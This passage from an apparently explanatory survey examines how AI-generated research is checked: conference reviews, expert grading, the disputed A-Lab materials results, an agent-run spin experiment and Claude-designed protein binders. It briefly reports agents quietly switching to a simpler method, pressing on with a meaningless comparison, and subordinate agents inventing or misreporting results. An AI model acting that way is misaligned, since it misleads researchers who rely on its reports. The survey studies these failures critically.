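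An expert on cross-validation could have doubted that result from the manuscript alone, and an expert on training methods would have recognised micro-batching. But a reviewer needs the code to find out that e never changed, and the logs to detect an invented number. The integrity checks in *Into the Unknown* started from those files, whereas a conference reviewer usually starts from the text and often doesn't look further.

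Beel and colleagues tested the system with an old model, GPT-4o, on one dataset in one research area, and a bachelor's student did most of the hands-on work. The failure rates they found do not apply to current systems. However, the training overlap in the second version shows that a more capable system can still make an error that reviewers of the text miss.

### A conference for AI authors

Most venues prohibit AI authors, so researchers have a reason to hide how much a model did. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) instead required an AI system as the main author. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held the conference online on 22 October 2025. The main reviewers were also AI systems, which *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) identifies as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with sample ICLR reviews in its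 prompt. The organisers' account, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), says people served as co-authors and additional reviewers.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions (19%), including one from Trehan and Chopra. Their submission reported that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training works less well on more strongly aligned models. Three AI reviewers scored it 4, 6 and 4, where 4 is a borderline accept and 6 a strong accept, and a human expert gave it a 4. The AI reviewer that gave the 6 found no significant weaknesses. The human and the other two AI reviewers criticised its narrow scope, and two of those three also wanted comparisons with stronger or different methods. The submission also passed the organisers' code audit.

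The accepted paper came from one of four attempts with the same set of AI agents, and the other three failed. In one, the agents were meant to combine a model that predicts how an uncertain environment will change with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. Training was slow, so the coding agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler, standard method. Another plan assumed a fixed dataset, although its method has to collect data as it learns. The agents also went ahead with a comparison even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

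Even in the successful attempt, the agents did not detect that some output was degenerate until a person intervened. People also helped to choose the ideas and tone down the claims in the draft. A reviewer who read only the finished paper would have learned little of this. Trehan and Chopra published the failures, but a developer who wanted to advertise a system could report only the acceptance.

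### Good ideas that did not work out

Experts can also review an idea before anyone works on it, which takes much less work than reviewing a finished project. Ding and colleagues cited evidence from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) that experts' ratings of ideas poorly predict results. For that study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about how to prompt language models. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

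The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the average scores, out of 10, with the scores the ideas alone had received in an earlier study.

| Measure | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
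| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The AI ideas began with significantly higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more and they lost the lead. It is less clear that the human ideas ended up better. If each review counts as a separate observation, the human projects score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, and when they are averaged into one score per project, none of the final differences is significant.

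Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which the reviewers of the ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could complete in three months. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

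A high rating therefore justifies an inexpensive trial of an idea, but it isn't a reason to expect success. The size of the gap may differ for current models, which are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found no later results for this test.

### Grading by people who had studied the question

Ordinary reviewers may know little about the exact question a paper addresses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better-informed reviewers. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked that paper's authors to grade the answer. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

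They used research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access.

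The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data-shift paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on the ambitious ones within hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The data-shift agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work, which one author called a "proof by example" fallacy.

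Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had misrepresented their work. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. Both papers might well have passed an integrity check, because their faults lay in the choice of experiments and the agents' conclusions from them.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, though it was milder than the human experts and mostly returned "Weak Reject". It listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. These results do not show that the AI reviewer can recognise good research, because it had no good paper to review and might have rejected any paper.

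The human graders were not neutral either, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and some of them helped to write the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The sample was very small, with only two papers. A further run on the data-shift question used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and produced much the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model, though stronger models have come out since.

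### When the experts are wrong

Human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

This randomness favours anyone who submits many papers. Lu and colleagues report that in the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. If a developer submits ten papers of that quality and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted.

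Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions with those of ICLR. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as the human committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. However, the human committees wrongly accepted 17% and wrongly rejected 52%, while the automated reviewer's error rates were the reverse. Wrongly accepting papers is the more harmful error when filtering the output of a system that can write thousands of them.

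The first version's automated reviewer, by contrast, was too harsh in a small test by Beel and colleagues. It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. Recent audits cited by Ding and colleagues found that AI reviewers overrate AI-written papers, mark down statements that disclose risks and reward confident overclaiming. Models would make different errors from the human reviewers they replaced.

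Experts can be wrong about facts as well as about quality. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations with definite answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of 50 at an average cost of under $3. At first it appeared to have got several more wrong, but the experts rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems were all correct.

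Treating the experts' solutions as the truth would have meant marking correct answers as wrong. The rechecking began with disagreements, so it could not expose an error that Astra and an expert had both made. Some of the physicists had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared errors a little more likely. Still, a calculation has a right answer that both sides can look for, while two committees that disagree about a paper's importance have no such way to settle the matter.

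The number of papers is also growing faster than the number of reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional automated feedback for its 2026 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper must be public, carry its authors' names, and come with a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, even with the five-paper limit.

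A video shows whether at least one person understands the result well enough to explain it, and it makes each submission take its author some time. It does not show that a proof is correct, which a proof assistant can check better.

### Where expert time helps most

Experts have limited time, so it makes sense to use it on judgements that programs make badly. Chandra and colleagues argue that a physicist faces a definite calculation only late in a project, after finding a good question and turning it into a solvable problem. In their experience, agents that propose new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting and are poor at switching to an easier, related problem when the first is too hard. Chandra and colleagues have not measured this and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

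In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but low in novelty and generality. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions. In development runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agents did, which suggests that an expert can greatly influence a project with very little work.

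Experts are also needed to decide what a result means. The data-shift paper's conclusion would not have followed from its experiments even if every one had run exactly as described.

Researchers also have knowledge that they rarely write down. Published papers describe the setup that finally worked and leave out the failed attempts, so models have few failures to learn from. An experienced researcher who saw a baseline 95% below its published level would repair it before comparing anything with it. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents lacked this judgement even when given detailed instructions.

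Most of these judgements are more useful during a project than after it. An expert who reviewed the personas project after five hours could have questioned the agent's choice of approach with more than four days left before the original deadline. The expert would have needed the power to redirect the work, though, because the agent responded to criticism by adding caveats.

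## The A-Lab: automated experiments and misread measurements

A reviewer usually has to accept a paper's measurements. A laboratory can take new measurements, but a person or a program still has to interpret them. In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the measurements concluded that it had not made any new materials.

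### From prediction to powder

The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by heating powders together. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose the lab's targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They selected compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so, and that should not react with air. Each compound also had to be marked "theoretical" in the Materials Project, meaning it was missing from the main database of known crystals.

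For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Software then identified the crystals in the product and estimated the proportion of each. If the target made up more than half of the product, the search for it ended. Otherwise, an algorithm used the result to choose the next recipe.

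Szymanski and colleagues describe how this worked for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes, heated to 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, all four produced the same two by-products. Calculations showed that turning these into the target would release very little energy (8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom), which makes a reaction slow. The algorithm tried other starting powders, and one mixture formed a different intermediate that would release 77 thousandths when it turned into the target. Heating that mixture to 1,000 °C gave a product that was 75% target.

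The original paper reported 41 successes among 58 targets. Two more compounds formed after people reground one sample and heated another to a higher temperature.

### What an X-ray pattern shows

X-rays reflect weakly from each layer of atoms in a crystal. At most angles the reflections cancel out, but they reinforce each other when

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The detector records a peak at each such angle, which chemists report as 2θ. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms. Their heights depend on where each element sits and how many electrons its atoms have.

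To identify a crystal, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts details of the structure, such as the spacing, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A close match is evidence for the structure only if other plausible structures match less well.

Disorder makes this hard. In a disordered compound, two or more elements share the same positions in the crystal at random, whereas in an ordered one each element has its own. Many real compounds are disordered, but the Materials Project lists only ordered structures because its calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place.

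One of the A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄. If its magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered, successive layers contain different proportions of the two metals, and the structure repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms then produce a peak at about 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, so the structure repeats every 2.10 ångströms. The peak at 21.1° disappears, while the strongest peaks stay where they were. The A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1°. Its spacing also matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a ratio of three to one, a kind of material chemists have studied for years.

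Other cases are harder to settle. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the two are hard to tell apart with X-rays. The predicted compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, in which they are ordered, has nearly the same diffraction pattern as a disordered compound known since the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, an ordered structure would produce an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The re-analysis

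These examples come from *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined all 43 reported products. It reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs and fitted known materials to them with the same refinement software that the A-Lab used. The table shows the problems it found in the 36 products that were supposed to contain more than 50% of the target.

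| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The fit was too poor to identify the compound | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. A mixture of two known compounds and two unreacted starting powders accounted for all the obvious peaks.

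Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, including CaFe₂P₂O₉. But other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so none was a discovery. Leeman and colleagues add that chemists may still be able to make the predicted ordered compounds with other recipes.

Leeman and colleagues worked from graphs, which are a poor substitute for the original data, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. This matters little where the published fit misses a large peak, but more where the argument depends on small differences in peak height. When ordered and disordered versions of a compound have nearly the same pattern, the re-analysis can show only that the A-Lab's makers had not demonstrated order. In those cases, Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because it explains the data without assuming anything new.

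### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, responded on LinkedIn in December 2023 to an earlier version of this criticism. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also provided new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. That evidence cannot show whether the products were ordered, since an ordered compound and its disordered version can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

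In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed this work. The count is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The 36 compounds in the table are a different set, which includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two made with human help.

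The correction withdraws the broad claim of novelty, and the revised paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The two groups still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made, partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partially disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

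They also disagree about the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues found that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues found that known materials could plausibly explain most of the original products. Szymanski and colleagues had the better data, but both groups relied on the same X-ray scans, and re-analysis cannot recover a peak that the scans did not cover.

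In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter definition from the start. They tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable, and compared ordered and disordered models with the measurements. Ten of the targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal. Three were previously unreported compounds with a predicted ordered structure.

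A model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula had put that chance above 50% for nine of those ten and at 20% or less for the three new compounds. Running such a model first could therefore prevent many failed experiments.

Novelty was also hard to check. Di Gianluca and colleagues had screened out known compounds mainly with the databases, but a later literature search found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, was in the main database of known crystals, yet the Materials Project still marked it "theoretical". The A-Lab's makers had used the same label, along with two other collections of published materials, to choose their targets.

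### How a misreading affects later experiments

A physical experiment tests a claim only through a measurement and its interpretation. Ding and colleagues note that the A-Lab's success depended on identifying its products reliably. Even if the robots weighed, mixed and heated every powder correctly, the software could still misidentify a known material as the target.

The A-Lab's refinement program learned to reduce a single number, the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. Its reward did not depend on whether another known material would fit equally well. A small missing peak may barely change this mismatch, but if an ordered structure would produce that peak, its absence can refute the claim that the material is ordered.

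When software interprets results inside the loop, its mistakes also affect later experiments. If it wrongly reports that the target makes up more than half of the product, the search stops too early. If it misidentifies a by-product, the error enters a database of observed reactions that the algorithm uses to rule out recipes. This database can reduce the number of experiments by up to 80%.

CaTiNiP₂O₉ had 72 possible combinations of starting powders and temperatures. The algorithm eliminated 24 of them because the A-Lab had already recorded calcium hydroxide turning into calcium oxide below 700 °C. That reaction is well established, but the algorithm would have eliminated the same combinations if the record had been false.

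People re-checked the A-Lab's diffraction patterns only after the experiments, so their corrections could not change which recipes it tried. Szymanski and colleagues consider the software generally reliable at identifying a sample's main component, but not at identifying every part of a mixture. Leeman and colleagues examined only the reported successes, so it is unclear how often misread by-products led the A-Lab to choose poor recipes.

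### Measurements the agent does not control

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026), a plan for connecting automated laboratories, calls the A-Lab "a cautionary case". The plan distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a workflow ran correctly, from validation, which means checking whether its result matches physical reality. Because an agent can reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want high-consequence actions checked against independent measurements that the agent does not control.

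For the A-Lab's products, one such measurement could be neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays similarly. A second program analyzing the same X-ray pattern would not be independent in this sense, because it would lack the same information as the first.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also recommend refinement software that flags cases it cannot judge instead of forcing a fit. Instruments that discard data while recording should log what they removed and why. An agent's freedom to act should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should grow only as evidence accumulates that the agent is reliable. These are still proposals, and the plan lists verification and validation across the whole experiment as a new goal for its first year.

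### A spin experiment that agents could reject

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan that put some of these ideas into practice. Language-model agents took separate roles in studying a diamond with many defects. The defects have spins, a magnetic property, that respond to microwave pulses. Each spin responds slightly differently, so their combined signal is hard to predict.

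One agent acted as principal investigator and could reject the others' work. It turned down 75 proposed research questions in about 30 hours before accepting a revised version of an idea it had rejected earlier. It then derived a rule for predicting the signal from any sequence of up to L pulses, as long as each spin's response stays the same throughout the sequence. Under this rule, L² + 1 different calibration measurements are necessary and sufficient. For three pulses, that is ten measurements, whereas the original proposal had shown only that 91 would be enough. A second agent checked the calculations on a supercomputer.

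The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because it could not distinguish the new rule from ordinary interpolation, which estimates missing values from nearby ones. In the second design, the two predicted different results. The agent fixed the criteria for success, failure and an inconclusive result before the experiment. To protect people and equipment, a separate safety agent also had to approve the design before any measurement, using limits on voltage and power that people had set.

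The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should leave the signal unchanged, and these controls tested whether it did. The agent running the instrument found that the signal had drifted upwards by 7.6% during the morning, then jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive despite the accurate predictions. Under the A-Lab's rule, by contrast, a match with the target was enough to end the search.

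The agents changed how they collected the data but kept the criteria. After two short trials, they ran the experiment for six hours, and it passed every test. The main quantity, a contrast between four signals left out of the calibration, was 40.0 ± 0.4 units. The new rule had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation had predicted zero. The agents had locked these predictions before they analysed the four signals.

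This is good evidence for the rule in the case they tested, but the agents' checks were not fully independent. The agent that ran the instrument also wrote its control software and kept the raw data on its own computer. The principal investigator judged the experiment from that agent's reports, and the agents that reviewed the final manuscript saw neither the data nor the code, so an error in the reports could have passed every review. All the measurements also came from one instrument under the agents' control, so the experiment did not meet the standard Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose.

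Mansouri and colleagues report no confirmation from outside their group, whereas outside laboratories have tested some AI-generated hypotheses in biology. They offer the data and analysis code on request. Mathematicians can check the proof without repeating the diamond experiment, but another laboratory would have to confirm the measurements with its own instrument and software. That laboratory could also test longer pulse sequences. The rule requires 17 calibration measurements for four pulses and 26 for five.

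## Co-Scientist and Claude in biology: outside laboratories and disputed novelty

In the diamond experiment, AI agents ran the instrument that tested their own rule. Biologists have tested other AI-generated hypotheses in laboratories that the AI systems did not control. Such tests can show whether a drug acts on liver cells or a designed protein sticks to its target, but not whether an idea is new. In September 2026, a biologist in Copenhagen disputed Anthropic's claim to a discovery.

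### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and ways to test them, and leaves the experiments to people. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a version built on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, and several specialised agents work on it.

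One agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. A second reviews each draft, using web searches to check it against earlier work. A third runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picking a winner from each pair. Another agent improves the hypotheses by simplifying them, extending them or borrowing from other ideas. The system also summarises why hypotheses tend to win or lose and passes this to the other agents, so each round influences the next even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

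The tournament produces Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A 200-point lead therefore means a 76% chance of winning, but the rating predicts only which hypothesis the ranking agent will prefer. In automated evaluations on 15 research goals, the hypotheses kept improving as the system used more computing time, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of their quality.

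### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. The goal was to find epigenetic changes (which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence) that help produce scar-forming cells. Co-Scientist proposed three targets that existing drugs could act on. Peltz picked two other drugs after reviewing the literature.

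The laboratory tested the drugs on hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that imitate some of the organ's structure. A summary chart by Gottweis and colleagues compares the drugs with untreated samples, a substance that induces fibrosis and one that inhibits it. According to Google DeepMind, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. One of these two, vorinostat, was already an approved cancer drug.

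This is good evidence that the two drugs affect fibrosis in organoids, but very weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs work, there are ten possible pairs of successes, and three of those pairs contain only drugs from Co-Scientist's group. Co-Scientist would therefore get both successes 30% of the time even if it chose no better than Peltz.

Gottweis and colleagues call the laboratory validation external and independent. The experiments took place outside Google, but the tester, Peltz, is a co-author of their paper and so was not disinterested.

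An organoid test also cannot show whether a safe dose would deliver enough of the drug to a patient's liver, what the drug would do to other organs, or whether it would reverse scarring that had built up over decades. Finding out whether the drug helps patients live longer requires a clinical trial.

Another test of Co-Scientist, on acute myeloid leukaemia, considered dose. The system suggested existing drugs, experts chose which ones to test, and the laboratory measured the concentration at which each drug halved the activity of leukaemia cells. If that concentration were 10 micromolar but the highest safe dose produced only 1 micromolar in the blood, the drug would pass the cell test but probably fail as a treatment. Gottweis and colleagues report that some candidates worked at concentrations that doctors could use. Because experts had filtered the list, the results do not show how often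 the system's suggestions succeed.

### Proteins made by two outside firms

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger test. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models designed small proteins meant to attach to 16 target proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein.

The models received a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run such a project. They had one or two days to research the targets, choose a binding site on each, run specialised design programs and rank 30 designs per target. People chose the targets, wrote the prompt and ordered the proteins. They made no design decisions, except that Shanehsazzadeh used a rule fixed in advance to pick 30 extra designs for one target.

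Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured binding. One target clumped and gave unusable results at both firms, which left 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these designs, 354 (26.8%) bound, and 14 targets had at least one binder. Success was marginal on two of the 14, with three binders among 90 designs for one target and one among 30 for the other.

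Both firms mainly used surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules as they attach to a surface. The laboratory fixes the designed protein to a sensor and passes the target over it in solution. If the two bind, the signal rises along a curve and levels off, then falls when plain liquid replaces the solution. The rates of attachment and release, k_on and k_off, give the dissociation constant:

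K_D = k_off / k_on

A lower K_D means tighter binding. Claude's best design against RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the winner of an earlier design competition tested on the same plate. In the simplest case, a target at concentration C occupies a fraction C/(C + K_D) of the binding sites, so RBX1 at 10 nanomolar would occupy about 72% of the sites on Claude's design and 18% of those on the competition winner. The other firm measured a K_D of 8.4 nanomolar for Claude's design, using RBX1 attached to a partner protein.

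A signal can also appear without binding, and software can misinterpret it, as the A-Lab's software did with a diffraction pattern. Twist's software produced acceptable fits for one design, but the signal rose and fell in rectangular steps. The same steps appeared when the laboratory used an unrelated protein. Such steps come from a difference between the liquids, so the design was recorded as a non-binder.

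### How independent the tests were

Anthropic chose and paid both firms. To limit bias, it shuffled the designs and did not reveal which model had made each one or how the designs had been ranked. Neither firm saw the other's data. Adaptyv confirms it did not know which model had produced which protein. The firm also sells laboratory testing to people who use AI agents, so it benefits if agents seem good at design.

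Anthropic reached the total of 354 by combining both firms' data. Adaptyv had classified 336 designs as binders, and Anthropic's rule for combining the data removed one of these and added 19 others. Anthropic wrote the rule after both firms had reported, and Claude applied it. Anthropic could therefore have chosen a favourable rule, but the effect is small, since Adaptyv's count alone gives a rate of 25.5%.

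The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Most designs did not bind, so two unrelated tests would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Anthropic released the protein sequences, the prompts and the raw binding curves. Anyone can recompute each label or apply a stricter rule, and another laboratory can make the proteins and measure them again. The release omits the measurements for the excluded target, so outsiders cannot check the decision to exclude it. Counting all 120 designs for that target as failures would lower the hit rate to 24.6%.

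Many of the designs are also variants of the same basic shape, so the total overstates how many independent designs were tested. On TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, 12 of 150 designs bound, but eight of those 12 shared one shape. When Shanehsazzadeh counted only the best-ranked design for each shape, 200 of 809 (24.7%) bound, so the overall result holds up.

### Comparing hit rates

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares the results with a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, calculated from a public database. The projects in that database had different targets, so the comparison is rough. Adaptyv had also run open competitions on six of the same targets and measured the entries in its own laboratory.

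| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Comparable competition entries that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv writes that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions. This claim is too strong, because the differences on the last two targets could easily be chance. On 15-PGDH, the "more than 3-fold higher" success rate comes from one binder on each side.

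The other four differences are too large to be chance, but Claude had an advantage on three of the targets. Its reading list included results from the TREM2, RBX1 and Nipah competitions, so it could learn from earlier successes. The list had no results for the fourth target, latent GDF-8, but the laboratory tested those designs without control proteins.

Comparing Claude's hit rate with another AI system's would be just as difficult. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the target, and it also depends on what counts as binding. Claude's overall rate falls from 27% to 15% if a binder must have a K_D below 100 nanomolar, and to 7% if the limit is 10 nanomolar. A fair comparison would need the same targets, assay and binding threshold.

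### From binding to treatment

A protein can bind tightly to its target and still do nothing useful. It may attach to a part of the target that plays no role in the disease, or also attach to other proteins and cause harm. Nobody tested whether Claude's designs changed what their targets do. Nobody determined the structure of a design bound to its target either, so every image of such a pair is a prediction.

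Adaptyv says the proteins have completed only the first step towards a medicine. Developers would next have to show that a protein is stable and that they can manufacture it reliably. They would then have to test its function in living cells, then in organoids or similar models, then in animals and people. The fibrosis drugs had reached the organoid stage, and at least one already had a safety record from its use against cancer.

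The binding results also show why the laboratory step was necessary. Claude ranked its designs mainly by computed confidence scores, which helped it choose among designs for the same target. Across the three main sets of designs, 49% of those ranked first bound, compared with 28% of all designs. But the scores were little help in predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, bound, although their median score was nearly as high as that of the designs for VEGF-A, a growth factor, where 54 of 90 bound. A known binder of the bacterial protein did attach in the same test, so the assay was working.

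Claude never saw the binding data during the project. Adaptyv calls this an open loop and wants agents to use each batch of measurements to create the next batch of designs. The laboratory would then become part of the evaluator, and a false signal such as the rectangular steps could influence later designs.

### An answer known inside one laboratory

An outside laboratory can also test whether a system reaches an answer that scientists have already confirmed but not published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which help antibiotic resistance spread. Closely related cf-PICIs occur in many species of bacteria, although the viruses that carry DNA between bacteria usually infect only a few species. The team had found that cf-PICIs build their own protein shells and attach tails from different viruses, and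 that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria.

In 2024, Penadés asked Co-Scientist why cf-PICIs occur in so many species. Within two days the system returned five ranked explanations, and the first was his team's unpublished answer. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

The experiments were already finished, so the system could not have influenced them. The answer was not publicly available for it to copy, but much of the reasoning was. New Scientist pointed out in 2025 that Co-Scientist had been given the team's 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from viruses. When they published it, the researchers thought the elements could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The unpublished finding was that they also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces,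 and that the system had put them together.

The objection and the reply can both be true. Co-Scientist took a short final step from published work, but the team had missed that step for years, perhaps because of the team's earlier assumption. Combining known results this way is useful, but a smaller achievement than working out the whole mechanism. The test also covered only one question, which Penadés already knew was worth asking. To estimate how often the system succeeds, researchers would need to test it on many questions with unpublished answers from different laboratories, and count the cases where it ranked the right answer low or missed it.

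### The enzyme announcement

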